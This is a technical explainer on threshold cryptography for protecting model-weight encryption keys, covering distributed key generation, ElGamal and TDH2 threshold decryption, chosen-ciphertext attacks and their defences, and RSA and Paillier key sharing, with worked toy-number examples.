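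According to *Reaching Consensus for Asynchronous Distributed Key Generation* (Abraham, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2021), the best earlier asynchronous protocols needed a number of rounds that grew with the number of parties, n, and traffic that grew as n⁴. The paper's own protocol reduced these to a constant expected number of rounds and traffic of about n³. *Quadratic Asynchronous DKG from Plain Setup* (Abraham, Bacho and Stern, 2026) reduced traffic to n² with constant rounds. An earlier protocol by Feng and Tang had already achieved these figures, but each party first had to post a public key whose length grew with n.

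| Protocol | Deadlines? | Corrupt holders tolerated among seven | Rounds | Traffic grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedersen, usual version | yes | 3 | 3 | n², plus broadcast |
| Gennaro and colleagues | yes | 3 | 6 | n², plus broadcast |
| Asynchronous, before 2021 | no | 2 | grows with n | n⁴ |
| Abraham and colleagues, 2021 | no | 2 | constant | about n³ |
| Abraham and colleagues, 2026 | no | 2 | constant | n² |

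Going from seven holders to 70 multiplies the traffic by 100 if it grows as n² and by 10,000 if it grows as n⁴. This growth matters for blockchains with hundreds of servers but not for a company with five holders.

Whether such a company can rely on deadlines is more debatable. Katz, who works for the key-management company Dfns, writes that small deployments on a local network assume synchrony in practice. Breidenbach and colleagues find the assumption unacceptable for servers spread around the world because delays are unpredictable. If the holders are people who create a wrapping key a few times a year, they can avoid the question by stopping the run whenever someone is missing and starting again later. An attacker could use these restarts to reject keys they dislike, but the resulting bias is harmless for ElGamal.

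### Measured times

Distributed key generation is fast enough for any plausible group of weight-key holders. *Adaptive Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Cryptosystems* (Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues, 2026) reports a time of 310 milliseconds for 16 nodes on different continents, with software that scales to 512 nodes. Its protocol, Janus, has a two-round version that produces an unbiased key and a one-round version that lets attackers shift the key by adding a number to it. Both versions keep the key secret even if most nodes are corrupt. If a node misbehaves, anyone can verify it with a 259-byte proof.

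*Threshold Signatures for Central Bank Digital Currencies* (2025) separates computing time from network time. With few nodes, sending messages took most of the time. As the group grew, computation became the larger part, taking up to 2.5 seconds for 52 nodes with a threshold setting of 32. In the mergeable protocol of Gurkan and colleagues, each of 64 parties needed 71 milliseconds to share a secret and 359 milliseconds to verify the overall record. With 8,192 parties, sharing took 8 seconds and verification took more than 42 seconds.

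Breidenbach and colleagues chose simplicity over speed. They designed their protocol for groups of 16 to 64 that create a key at most once every 15 minutes. They based it on a design from a textbook by Dan Boneh and Victor Shoup. Katz knew of only one other explicit protocol that prevents bias and always finishes. One of Katz's own protocols is for small groups that need keys often. After one round of preparation, the holders can create any number of keys in two rounds each. The work grows with the number of possible groups of corrupt holders. If two of five holders are corrupt, there are ten possible groups.

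*Adaptively Secure, Universally Composable Distributed Generation of Discrete-Logarithm Based Keys* (Ek, Melissaris and Roy, 2026) presents a three-round protocol that always finishes if most holders are honest, even when attackers choose which holders to compromise as the protocol runs.

### Separating the dealers from the holders

The people who keep the shares don't have to help create the key. In the Chainlink design, a group of dealers creates the key for a separate group of recipients, who need not send any messages or even be online. Breidenbach and colleagues mention backup devices with no network connection. Each recipient later takes a package of encrypted data from the dealers, checks it and decrypts their own share.

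A company could run the protocol on five servers and store the shares on five smartcards. But it would have to choose the servers' owners as carefully as the card holders, because if all the owners collude, they can add up their servers' secrets and recover the key without any of the cards.

The same method can transfer an existing key to a new group without reassembling it. Suppose the company wants to move from the 2-of-3 arrangement above to 3-of-5. Holders 1 and 2 have the shares 57 and 72, with Lagrange weights 2 and −1. Holder 1's weighted share is 114, or 17 modulo 97, and holder 2's is −72, or 25. These add up to the key, 42, so each holder can deal their weighted share to the new holders as if it were a fresh secret. If they use the random polynomials 17 + 6x + 3x² and 25 + 9x + 4x², the new holders get shares on 42 + 15x + 7x², the polynomial from the original 3-of-5 example.

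The new holders must check that the old ones dealt the right numbers. Anyone can compute 16⁵⁷ = 25 × 278 = 337 from the values published in the first run. Squaring 337 gives 370, which must match the 16¹⁷ that holder 1 publishes for the new polynomial. The public key remains 25, so the training cluster doesn't need to change anything.

Existing holders can also replace their shares while keeping the key, by dealing one another shares of random polynomials that are 0 at x = 0. If the three lines are 4x, 9x and 2x, the joint line becomes 42 + 30x and the new shares are 72, 5 and 35. A thief with holder 1's old share and holder 2's new one would compute 2 × 57 − 5 = 109, or 12 modulo 97, instead of the key, 42. *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) builds both procedures into a system meant to run for years, and ties each request to one generation of shares so that nobody mixes generations by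 accident.

Neither procedure cancels the old shares, so security depends on the original holders deleting theirs.

### Which keys this produces

DKG works directly for key pairs in which the private key is a random number modulo the order of a group and the public key is the group's generator raised to that number. ElGamal keys on elliptic curves such as P-256 have this form. Adding private keys then corresponds to multiplying public keys, which is the only property the protocol needs.

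Some newer public-key systems have a similar property but need an extra proof. *PIVOT* uses isogenies (maps between elliptic curves), which researchers hope will resist quantum computers. Its shares and its public key belong to different mathematical structures, so each dealer has to prove that it used the same secret for both. Without this proof, a dealer could share one number and put another into the public key.

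Holders can create a symmetric wrapping key by adding random contributions too, but the result has no public key to encrypt to, and they can't use it with AES unless they reassemble it or run a joint computation that takes much more work. An RSA key needs a modulus made from two primes that nobody knows, and simply adding contributions doesn't produce one. Lattice-based keys must consist of small numbers, and Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) are among those designing separate protocols for them.

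Distributed key generation can't reproduce an existing key. If a dealer created the company's current wrapping key, resharing it among new holders doesn't remove any copy the dealer kept. The company has to generate a new key jointly and rewrap its data keys with it.

### NIST's category and TORTL

Category N4 of the threshold call by Brandão and Peralta is for generating keys that fit NIST's existing standards. It covers elliptic-curve, RSA, lattice-based and hash-based keys, as well as secret random bits. A submitted protocol must be interchangeable with ordinary key generation, so that software can use the public key regardless of how the holders created it.

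By October 2026, NIST had listed 60 previews of planned submissions, and 11 of them included key generation. Ten of those also propose a signature scheme. The other, TORTL, covers only key generation, for both elliptic-curve and lattice-based keys. A company that wants to share a decryption key might find this more useful than a protocol designed around signatures, and having one design for both types of key could simplify a later move to quantum-resistant encryption.

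TORTL's latest description is dated October 19, 2026, and the team has declared that patents or pending patents may apply. The full submission must include open-source code, measured performance and more detail on the patents. Until then, a company that needs a shared elliptic-curve key has better-studied choices.

### Three holders on one administrator's machines

The published values of a completed run show that the shares fit the public key, but not that three separate parties took part, because one person can act as all three holders and produce the same values.

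This can also happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose the security, research and legal departments each hold a share, but all three run the software on virtual machines that one administrator maintains. The administrator can read 10, 20 and 12 from the machines' memory, or take any two shares from a backup, and compute 42. Raising the threshold to 3-of-3 doesn't help, because the administrator can get all three shares. The company still has to trust one person, as it would with a dealer, and that person can recover the key at any time.

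An auditor therefore has to look beyond the record of the run and find out who administers each machine, who can restore its backups and who wrote the software. The auditor also has to check the public keys that protect the private messages, because Breidenbach and colleagues assume that all parties start with one another's genuine keys. An operator who supplied false keys could read each private value and pass it on without causing any check to fail.

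As with Feldman's scheme, the holders should also compare the public key, 25, with the one the training cluster uses. If an intruder has replaced the cluster's copy with 171, the intruder can unwrap every new data key with the matching private key, 7.

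## Decrypting with ElGamal key shares without reassembling the key

Generating a key jointly does little good if the holders later send their shares to a combiner, because the combiner can then reconstruct the whole key. In threshold decryption, each holder applies their share to one ciphertext and sends only the result, called a partial decryption. With three partial decryptions, the combiner can unwrap one data key and nothing else. Yvo Desmedt and Yair Frankel published this method for ElGamal keys in 1989.

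The example below uses the 3-of-5 split of the private key 42. The shares are 64, 3, 53, 20 and 1, and the public key is 25.

### Wrapping the data key

When the training cluster saves a checkpoint, it uses ElGamal as a KEM:

1. It draws a random exponent, say 10, and computes 16¹⁰ = 216 modulo 389.
2. It raises the public key to the same exponent, which gives the shared value, 25¹⁰ = 164.
3. It hashes 164 into a symmetric key and encrypts the data key with it.
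4. It stores 216 and the wrapped data key next to the weight file, and deletes the 10, the 164 and the data key.

Unwrapping the data key means computing 164 again. Someone with the whole private key would compute 216⁴².

### Combining three partial decryptions

Holders 1, 3 and 5 can reach the same value without anyone computing 42:

1. The combiner sends 216 to the holders.
2. Each holder raises 216 to the power of their share and returns the result.
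3. The combiner raises each result to the power of that holder's Lagrange weight.
4. The combiner multiplies the three numbers, which gives 164, and hashes it to unwrap the data key.

| Holder | Share | Partial decryption | Lagrange weight | Result of step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 335 | 14 | 223 |
| 3 | 53 | 93 | 23 | 102 |
| 5 | 1 | 216 | 61 | 77 |

The product is 216^(14 × 64 + 23 × 53 + 61 × 1), and the exponent is the same sum that recovers 42 from the shares.

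The combiner can use the first three replies to arrive, since it applies the weights itself. The holders don't need to talk to one another or know who else is taking part.

*Threshold Modes in Elliptic Curves* (Hallam-Baker, 2023), an expired internet draft, describes a two-party version for documents on a server. The private key is the sum of two numbers, one held by a key service and the other by the user, with a different split for each user. The service can refuse a request but can't decrypt anything alone. A developer could use the same arrangement with a customer who runs the model on their own hardware.

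### What a partial decryption reveals

To find holder 1's share from 216 and 335, the combiner would have to solve a discrete logarithm. (Holder 5's reply gives the share away, because raising 216 to the power 1 leaves it unchanged. A random 256-bit share is practically never 1.)

Two colluding holders learn nothing from the other holders' partial decryptions beyond the shared value that the group meant to release, because they can compute those partial decryptions from that value and their own replies. For example, if holders 3 and 5 sent 93 and 216 and have learned that the shared value is 164, they can calculate 164⁷ × 93³³ × 216⁵⁸ = 335, which is what holder 1 sent. The exponents 7, 33 and 58 are the Lagrange weights for finding a parabola's value at 1 from its values at 0, 3 and 5.

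An eavesdropper who collects three of the holders' replies can compute 164 just as the combiner does, so the holders should encrypt their replies to the combiner.

### Proving that a partial decryption is correct

If holder 3 returns 321 instead of 93, the combiner gets 249 instead of 164 and the tag check on the wrapped data key fails. Each holder can attach a proof that they used their real share, so the combiner can tell which reply is false. The usual proof comes from David Chaum and Torben Pedersen (1992).

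The published values of Feldman's scheme let anyone compute 16⁵³ = 42 for holder 3. The holder has to show that the exponent that turns 16 into 42 also turns 216 into 93:

1. Holder 3 draws a random number, say 7, and computes 16⁷ = 171 and 216⁷ = 369.
2. Holder 3 hashes these two numbers together with the 93 to get a challenge, say 4.
3. Holder 3 sends the 93, the challenge and the response 7 + 4 × 53, which is 25 modulo 97.
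4. The combiner computes 16²⁵ ÷ 42⁴ = 171 and 216²⁵ ÷ 93⁴ = 369, hashes them with the 93 and checks that the result is 4.

The false reply 321 is 216²⁴, so holder 3 would need one response that fits the exponent 53 in the first calculation and 24 in the second. Whatever numbers holder 3 commits to in step 1, at most one challenge allows this. The chance of getting that challenge is at most 1 in 97 here and about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ in a group of the size used in practice.

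The random number in step 1 must be new each time. If holder 3 used 7 again and the next challenge were 9, the response would be 96. Anyone could then subtract the responses (96 − 25 = 71) and divide by the difference between the challenges, 5, to get the share, 53.

With these proofs, the combiner discards false replies, so a 3-of-5 key works even if two holders lie, as long as the other three respond honestly. In general, a k-of-n key tolerates t liars if n is at least k + t. Without proofs, error correction could handle only one liar among five.

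A combiner with five replies could also skip the proofs and try each of the ten groups of three until the tag check succeeds. This is practical with five holders but infeasible with many. If every group fails, the combiner also can't tell whether a holder lied or the file is damaged.

### Disguising a ciphertext

Plain ElGamal becomes unsafe once holders answer requests from someone they don't fully trust. Suppose 216 belongs to an unreleased model that the holders would refuse to unlock. An intruder has taken over a machine allowed to load a small test model, and the holders routinely approve its requests.

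The intruder multiplies 216 by 16⁵ = 221 to get 278 and submits this as the wrapped key of the test model. Holders 1, 3 and 5 return 380, 193 and 278, which combine to 97. The intruder then computes 25⁵ = 169 from the public key and divides 97 by 169 to get 164, the shared value for the unreleased model. No holder has seen 216, and their records contain only a request for the test model.

This is a chosen-ciphertext attack, in which an attacker learns about one ciphertext by having others decrypted. The proofs of correct decryption don't prevent it, because all three holders answered correctly.

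A single key server can often prevent the attack by checking the result before releasing it. It would compute 97, find that its hash doesn't open the wrapped data key, and return an error. The holders can't do this, because none of them has the 97 before the combiner puts their replies together, and by then the combiner has it. Shoup and Gennaro (2001), in *Securing Threshold Cryptosystems against Chosen Ciphertext Attack*, explain that the same problem rules out most practical encryption schemes with chosen-ciphertext security for threshold decryption. The holders need a test they can run on the ciphertext alone, before they use their shares.

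Such a test is harder to design than it looks. In 1993, Chae Hoon Lim and Pil Joong Lee proposed two systems that each included one, and Yair Frankel and Moti Yung broke both systems in 1995.

Another idea is for the sender to prove that they know the random exponent, as contributors to a jointly generated key do with a proof of possession. The intruder couldn't do this because they don't know the exponent of 278. Several papers claimed that this scheme, which Shoup and Gennaro call TDH0, was secure, but nobody had a valid proof. The usual argument extracts the exponent by rewinding the attacker and running it again with a different challenge. Shoup and Gennaro describe an attacker whose requests depend on one another so that answering t of them takes about 2ᵗ runs. They claim only that known methods can't prove TDH0 secure, not that it is insecure.

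### TDH2

Shoup and Gennaro's solution, TDH2, has the sender compute a second value with the same random exponent and prove that the exponents match. It needs a second generator, for which the example again uses 13. The training cluster wraps the data key as follows:

1. It computes 216 and 164 with the random exponent 10, as before, and encrypts the data key under the hash of 164.
2. It also computes 13¹⁰ = 348.
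3. It draws another random number, say 3, and computes 16³ = 206 and 13³ = 252.
4. It hashes the encrypted data key, a label and the numbers 216, 206, 348 and 252 to get a challenge, say 6.
5. It computes the response 3 + 6 × 10 = 63 and stores the encrypted data key, the label, 216, 348, 6 and 63.

Before using their share, each holder computes 16⁶³ ÷ 216⁶ and 13⁶³ ÷ 348⁶, which should equal 206 and 252. The holder then hashes both results with the rest of the ciphertext and refuses to use the share unless the hash is 6.

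The intruder can still disguise the two main values, changing 216 to 278 and 348 to 113. If the challenge stayed the same, the intruder could also easily adjust the response, from 63 to 93. But the challenge is a hash of the whole ciphertext, so changing 216 changes the challenge. Computing a response to the new challenge requires the exponent 10, which the intruder doesn't know.

The second value makes a security proof possible without rewinding. Anyone who knows the exponent that turns the public key into the second generator can decrypt without the private key. Here that exponent is 51, since 13 = 25⁵¹. Because 51 × 78 is 1 modulo 97, 348⁷⁸ gives 164. In the proof, an imaginary party uses this shortcut to answer all the attacker's requests. Since that party never needs the private key, the answers can't help the attacker break the encryption.

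In a real system, the shortcut would be a backdoor. Anyone who secretly set the second generator to the public key raised to a power they knew could unwrap every data key without help from any holder. An auditor should therefore check how the company chose the generator, as with Pedersen's scheme.

The proof treats the hash function as perfectly random and assumes that a variant of the Diffie–Hellman problem is hard. The variant is to tell whether three numbers are a matching public key, ciphertext value and shared value, as 25, 216 and 164 are here. A quantum computer could solve it. Shoup and Gennaro's other scheme, TDH1, relies on a weaker assumption but is slower because its second generator changes with every ciphertext.

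Their proof also covers only attackers who choose which holders to corrupt before the key exists. Shoup's *Back to the future* (2025) removes this restriction with a small change to TDH2. One variant can replace TDH2 in a running system without a new public key, so the company wouldn't have to rewrap its data keys.

### Checking that a value belongs to the group

Holders must also reject numbers outside the group. Modulo 389, the number 388 isn't a power of 16, and its square is 1. If an attacker submits 388 in place of 216, holder 3, whose share is odd, returns 388, and holder 4, whose share is even, returns 1, so each reply reveals the last bit of that holder's share.

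The TDH2 proof doesn't reliably prevent this, because an attacker who submits 388 can pass its check whenever the challenge is even, and can keep trying until it is. The holder should therefore check that the 97th power of each submitted value is 1. With the elliptic curve P-256, the holder only needs to check that the submitted point is on the curve and isn't the neutral element. Skipping such a check can be much more serious in groups of numbers modulo a large prime, because an attacker may be able to collect many bits of a share.

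### Releasing a checkpoint

The label in a TDH2 ciphertext is readable text that nobody can change without invalidating the proof. Shoup and Gennaro intended it for release policies, such as a court order that lets an agency decrypt only certain people's messages from certain dates. For model weights, the label could contain the checkpoint's name, its security class and a hash of the encrypted file. Story Foundation, which supports a blockchain, uses a TDH2 label to tie each ciphertext to one storage vault.

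A full release could go like this:

1. The operator sends all five holders the TDH2 ciphertext, the reason for the request, and the loader's attestation with a fresh public key.
2. Each holder runs the checks in the table below and decides whether to approve.
3. A holder who approves computes a partial decryption with its proof, encrypts both to the loader's public key and sends them.
4. The loader, acting as combiner, checks the ciphertext and the proofs, combines three valid replies and unwraps the data key.
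5. The loader decrypts the weights and deletes the shared value and the data key.

Having the loader combine the replies means that one machine learns the data key instead of two.

| What the holder checks | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Both values belong to the group | the reply leaks part of the share |
| The ciphertext's proof is valid | the request is a disguised form of another ciphertext |
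| The label matches the checkpoint in the request | the holder approves one model and unlocks another |
| The attestation is valid and covers the public key | the reply goes to a thief's machine |
| The request comes from someone entitled to make it | an intruder on the operator's machine gets an automatic yes |

Anyone can encrypt to a public key, so the label shows what the sender wrote without identifying the sender. An outsider could wrap their own data key, label it as the company's latest checkpoint and swap in a different weight file. The training cluster should therefore sign each ciphertext.

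Holders whose servers answer many requests can also protect their shares from attacks that measure power use or timing. Hallam-Baker recommends splitting the private number differently for each operation. For example, holder 3 could write 53 as 30 + 23, compute 216³⁰ = 208 and 216²³ = 223, and multiply them to get 93.

### Keeping records

Each holder should log the time, the requester, the label, a hash of the ciphertext, the loader's public key and the decision, including refusals. The log shouldn't contain the partial decryption, because anyone who obtained three holders' logs could then unlock the data key. An auditor can compare the five logs with the loader's record. If the loader unwrapped a data key with fewer than three logged approvals, that suggests missing entries or stolen shares.

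Logs can't expose holders who act outside the system. Three of them can combine their shares to recover the key, 42, and sell it. With ordinary ElGamal shares, every group of three recovers the same 42, so the key doesn't show which group sold it. Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* that such a group can sell a decryption key that doesn't identify any of its members, and they propose making these keys traceable.

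### Approvals from different requests

In TDH2, a partial decryption depends on the ciphertext and the share but not on the request. On Monday, an operator asks to load a checkpoint for a safety test, and holders 1 and 3 agree while the others refuse. On Thursday, the operator asks to load the same checkpoint for a customer, and only holder 5 agrees. Neither request has three approvals, but the operator now has the partial decryptions 335, 93 and 216, which are enough to compute 164.

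*Context-Dependent Threshold Decryption and Its Applications* (Boneh, Bünz and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a decryption context, an extra input that the holders use when they decrypt. Partial decryptions made for different contexts don't combine. The holders could use a hash of the whole request as the context, so that approvals for Monday's request couldn't be used for Thursday's. The paper gives one construction based on ElGamal and another that adds contexts to any threshold scheme with chosen-ciphertext security, without changing how the sender encrypts.

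Without contexts, the holders can reduce the risk by encrypting each reply to the fresh key of one attested loader whose software deletes unused replies. Unlike a context, which is part of the cryptography, this protection depends on the loader's hardware.

### Messages and milliseconds

A release takes one round of messages, with a request to each holder and a reply from each, which makes at most ten messages for five holders. On a 256-bit curve, a reply with its proof is about 100 bytes. Each holder performs seven exponentiations, four to check the ciphertext and three to produce the reply. The combiner performs 19 if the first three replies are valid.

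*Thetacrypt* (Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) timed an open-source implementation of TDH2 on rented machines with one virtual processor per node. The table shows how many requests per second the system could handle before delays rose sharply.

| Nodes | Needed to decrypt | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 64 |
| 31 | 11 | 8 or 16 (the paper gives both) |
| 127 | 43 | 2 |

At 64 requests per second, a node spends at most about 16 milliseconds of processor time on each request, including checking the other nodes' proofs and combining the replies. Moving the nodes from one data centre to four regions barely changed these rates but made each request slower, as average round trips between nodes rose from about 0.65 milliseconds to between 43 and 100 milliseconds. Message size made little difference because the system encrypts only a symmetric key with TDH2.

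Slow nodes don't delay a release either. In a five-minute test with 31 nodes, a quorum finished in about a quarter of the time that 95% of the nodes needed.

Even a few hundred milliseconds for decryption would be negligible, because loading a large checkpoint takes many minutes and getting three people to review the request takes longer still.

### Checks that a library leaves to its user

pkg.go.dev's *tdh2easy* (2024) documents a TDH2 library in the Go language. Its function for combining replies requires the caller to have verified the ciphertext and every reply beforehand. A program that skips these calls would still work in every test with honest parties. The library's key generation function also returns the whole private key, which makes the machine that runs it a dealer.

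Another library, tecdh, performs only the shared exponentiation. In *Announcing the tecdh Crate*, Sorokovikov and Varlakov (2026) write that Lockness, a Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust project, maintains the library, and they recommend generating its keys with a distributed protocol. According to *tecdh 0.3.0* on docs.rs, the parties must authenticate all messages, agree on one another's indices and use a new identifier for every run to prevent replay of old messages. The function takes the other side's public key and returns the shared value. A company that used it to unwrap data keys would have to add TDH2's ciphertext check itself to prevent the 278 attack.

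An auditor can test for both omissions by submitting a valid ciphertext with one number changed. Every holder should reject it before computing anything with their share.

NIST's threshold call may not produce a standard for TDH2. Its category for decryption with NIST's own schemes covers RSA and lattices, so ElGamal falls under the category for special public-key encryption. At least four of the six previews NIST lists in that category are for quantum-resistant schemes.

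### One approval for each ciphertext

Threshold decryption requires separate approval for each ciphertext. The value 164 doesn't help the combiner decrypt any other checkpoint, so three holders have to approve each one.

But a combiner that keeps the data key, or the 164, can decrypt the same file again at any time, without sending the holders another request or leaving anything in their logs. Replacing the shares or the wrapping key doesn't change this, and re-encrypting the checkpoint under a new data key doesn't protect copies of the old file. The holders should therefore treat every approval as permanent.

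## Decrypting with RSA and Paillier key shares

TDH2 is an option only if the software that wraps the data key supports it, and few products do. Many hardware security modules and cloud key services can already encrypt with RSA. A company that splits an RSA private key can keep using those products to wrap data keys, because the public key has the same form as any other RSA public key, and only the holders of the key shares need special software.

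Paillier encryption, published in 1999 and related to RSA, lets anyone add two encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Both systems rely on the difficulty of factoring a large number, which complicates the arithmetic of shares and makes it much harder to create a key without a dealer.

### Exponents that the holders can't divide

An RSA public key consists of a modulus, which is the product of two secret primes, and a public exponent. Suppose the primes are 11 and 23, so the modulus is 253, and the public exponent is 7. The training cluster encrypts the data key 35 by computing 35⁷ = 62 modulo 253, and someone with the private exponent, 63, computes 62⁶³ modulo 253 to get 35 back.

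This works because powers modulo 253 repeat every 110 steps, and 7 × 63 = 441 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 110. Powers of a square repeat every 55 steps, so for squares the private exponent can be 8 (7 × 8 = 56). Anyone who knows the 55 can find the 8 by dividing 1 by 7 modulo 55. The holders therefore must not know the 55, whereas everyone knows the 97 in the ElGamal example.

Suppose a dealer splits the 8 into 2-of-3 shares using the line 8 + 20x modulo 55. The shares are 28, 48 and 13, and the Lagrange weights for holders 1 and 3 are 3/2 and −1/2. To clear the fractions, the combiner would have to divide by 2 modulo 55. It can't leave them in the exponent either, because raising a number to the power 1/2 means taking a square root, which is as hard as factoring the modulus.

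Desmedt and Frankel noticed this obstacle in 1989. Later designs avoided it with shares that grew with the number of holders, or with several rounds of messages. Shoup wrote in *Practical Threshold Signatures* (2000) that it "is not really a problem at all". He multiplies the weights by the factorial of the number of holders, which makes them whole numbers because every denominator divides that factorial. For three holders the factorial is 6, and the weights become 9 and −3. The weighted sum of the shares is 9 × 28 − 3 × 13 = 213, which is 48 modulo 55, or six times the private exponent.

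Shoup designed the scheme for signatures, but signing and decrypting with RSA use the same private exponent in the same way. To decrypt 62:

1. The combiner sends 62 to holders 1 and 3.
2. Each holder raises it to 12 times their share, where 12 is the factorial 6 times 2. The 2 makes the result a square. Holder 1 returns 62³³⁶ = 4 and holder 3 returns 62¹⁵⁶ = 26.
3. The combiner raises the replies to twice the whole-number weights, 18 and −6, which gives 31 and 36. Their product is 104.
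4. This 104 is 35¹⁴⁴, because the factor 12 has entered twice, and the ciphertext 62 is 35⁷. The extended Euclidean algorithm, a standard way to combine two whole numbers into their greatest common divisor, finds that 2 × 144 − 41 × 7 = 1.
5. The combiner computes 104² = 190 and 62⁻⁴¹ = 140, and multiplies them to get 35.

Nobody needs the 55 at any point. The factorial also stays manageable, at 120 for five holders and 525 bits for 100.

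The combiner can check the result by encrypting it, since 35⁷ mod 253 must equal 62. A mismatch means that at least one reply was false, but doesn't identify who sent it. To make false replies traceable, each holder attaches a proof like the one for ElGamal, but with longer random numbers because the holders don't know the order of the group of squares modulo 253, which is 55.

Shoup's scheme requires the public exponent to be a prime larger than the number of holders. If it were 3 here, every combination of 144 and 3 would be a multiple of 3, so the combiner could never get 1. The usual RSA exponent, 65,537, is prime and larger than the number of holders any company would have.

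The modulus must be a product of safe primes, which are primes p for which (p − 1)/2 is also prime. Here, 11 gives 5 and 23 gives 11. Their product, the hidden number 55, has no small factors, and the proofs of correct decryption rely on this. Ordinary key generators don't look for safe primes, so a company that splits an RSA key it already uses may not have this guarantee.

Cloudflare has published open-source code for the scheme. According to its documentation, *RSA Threshold Signatures*, the code relies on a trusted dealer. It is written for signing, so a company would have to adapt it for decryption.

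### Who removes the padding

RSA without padding always turns the same data key into the same ciphertext, so anyone can test a guess at the data key by encrypting it. In practice, the sender first applies OAEP padding, which combines the data key with fixed bytes and a random number and scrambles them with a hash function. The recipient decrypts the ciphertext, unscrambles the result and rejects it if the fixed bytes are wrong.

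When the private key is split, the combiner removes the OAEP padding and the holders see only the ciphertext, so they can't tell whether the padding is correct or which model the data key belongs to. OAEP lets the sender attach a label, but the label's hash is inside the encrypted part, where the holders can't check it.

An intruder who controls the combiner can exploit this much as with plain ElGamal. The intruder multiplies 62 by 2⁷ = 128, which gives 93 modulo 253, and submits 93 as the wrapped key of a harmless test model. The holders' replies combine to 70, which the intruder halves to recover 35. Padding doesn't prevent this, because the intruder can ignore the failed padding check, halve the number and remove the padding as usual. Brandão and Peralta warn that misusing the bare RSA operation can create "a dangerous decryption oracle", a service that decrypts whatever an attacker submits.

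The holders could remove the padding in a joint computation, so that no one saw the unchecked result, but hash functions are slow to compute that way. An enclave could instead act as combiner and release only data keys with correct padding, but this brings back the risk of forged attestations. The simplest remedy is for the training cluster to sign each ciphertext along with a readable label, and for the holders to reject anything unsigned. An intruder who steals the signing key can still get 93 accepted, which the proof in a TDH2 ciphertext would prevent.

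As late as 2001, Fouque and Pointcheval counted only two efficient threshold schemes that resist chosen-ciphertext attacks (*Threshold Cryptosystems Secure against Chosen-Ciphertext Attacks*).

### Adding encrypted numbers with Paillier

Paillier encryption works modulo the square of an RSA modulus. With the primes 3 and 5, the RSA modulus is 15 and its square is 225. To encrypt 4, the sender picks a random number, say 2, and computes 16⁴ × 2¹⁵ = 173 modulo 225, where 16 is the RSA modulus plus one. Encrypting 7 with the random number 7 gives 16⁷ × 7¹⁵ = 133 modulo 225.

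Multiplying the two ciphertexts gives 59. The private key's owner raises 59 to a secret exponent, which also happens to be 16, and gets 166. Since 166 = 1 + 11 × 15, the message is 11, the sum of 4 and 7.

Fouque, Poupard and Stern (2001) published the first threshold version of Paillier in *Sharing Decryption in the Context of Voting or Lotteries*. Soon afterwards, Damgård and Jurik (2001) presented a simpler one in *A Generalisation, a Simplification and Some Applications of Paillier’s Probabilistic Public-Key System*. Both schemes use Shoup's factorial but don't need the Euclidean step. With three holders, the replies combine to an encoding of 144 times the message, and the combiner divides by 144 modulo the public modulus.

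Damgård and Jurik warn that the choice of secret exponent matters. Paillier's original exponent would be 4 here, the least common multiple of 3 − 1 and 5 − 1. The holders would then compute 59⁴ = 211 modulo 225, which is 1 + 14 × 15. Anyone who already knew the message was 11 could divide 14 by 11 modulo 15 to get the exponent, 4, and use it to factor 15. The exponent 16 avoids this because it is a multiple of 4 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, so the result reveals only the message.

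The addition property is useful in elections, where the authorities multiply all the encrypted votes and decrypt only the total. It has little use for a weight key, because an operator can wrap all of a file's data keys under one key, which takes only one threshold decryption and doesn't need Paillier. The operator could instead use the property to merge several wrapped data keys into a single ciphertext. Raising a Paillier ciphertext to a power multiplies its message, so the operator could shift each 256-bit key into its own position and add them up, as Fouque and colleagues do with the votes for different candidates. A 3,072-bit modulus has room for 11 such keys, so the 707 data keys of Qwen3-32B in the CryptoTensors format would take 65 threshold decryptions. Each holder could repeat the multiplications to check which keys a request covered.

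The same property makes the disguise attack easier. An intruder can multiply 173 by 16 to get 68, which encrypts 5. Once the holders decrypt it, the intruder subtracts 1 to get the original 4. Fouque and colleagues don't claim that their scheme resists chosen-ciphertext attacks, since Paillier encryption doesn't resist them even with a single key owner.

### Making a modulus that nobody can factor

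With ElGamal, the holders can generate a key without a dealer by adding up random contributions. But an RSA or Paillier modulus must be the product of two primes, and a sum of random numbers is rarely prime. The holders therefore have to multiply two secret sums and test whether both are prime, without revealing either.

Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin published the first efficient protocol in 1997. Burkhardt, Damgård and colleagues, in *Improved Distributed RSA Key Generation Using the Miller-Rabin Test*, describe a current form of it, which works like this:

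1. Each of three holders picks a part of each candidate. Let the parts be 3, 4 and 4 for the first and 7, 8 and 8 for the second, so the candidates are 11 and 23.
2. The holders use a secure multiplication protocol to compute the product, 253, without revealing the candidates, and publish it.
3. Holder 1 picks a random test number, say 3. Holder 1 then subtracts their parts from 253 + 1 and divides by 4, which gives 61, and publishes 3⁶¹ = 223 modulo 253.
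4. Holders 2 and 3 each add up their own two parts, divide by 4 and use the negative result as the exponent. Both publish 3⁻³ = 75.
5. The holders multiply the three values. If both candidates are prime, the product is always 1 or −1. Here it is 1.

If one of the candidates isn't prime, the test may still pass up to half the time, so the holders repeat it with dozens of test numbers.

About one in 530 random odd 1,536-bit numbers is prime, so the two candidate factors of a 3,072-bit modulus are both prime in only about one in 280,000 attempts. Practical protocols first discard candidates divisible by small primes.

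A two-party protocol from 2018 took 35 seconds to generate a 2,048-bit RSA modulus, and each party exchanged 1.9 GB of data, according to a talk transcript on diyhpl.us, *Scalable RSA Modulus Generation with Dishonest Majority*. *Diogenes* (Chen, Hazay and colleagues, 2021) scaled up to 1,000 parties and generated a modulus of the same length in under 6 minutes against passive attackers and under 25 minutes against active ones. Burkhardt and colleagues point out that others later found attacks on Diogenes in real systems, which some of its optimizations made possible.

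Burkhardt and colleagues replaced Boneh and Franklin's test with the Miller–Rabin test, which needs only one repetition for large random candidates. With three parties and an honest majority, their check was 3.5 to 20 times faster. These figures are for a single check against passive attackers, so they don't show how long a whole key would take to generate. A three-party version that withstands one active attacker was 1.8 to 4 times slower. More recently, Zhang, Tian and colleagues proposed a protocol in *Secure Distributed RSA Modulus Generation Revisited* that they describe as faster and needing less communication.

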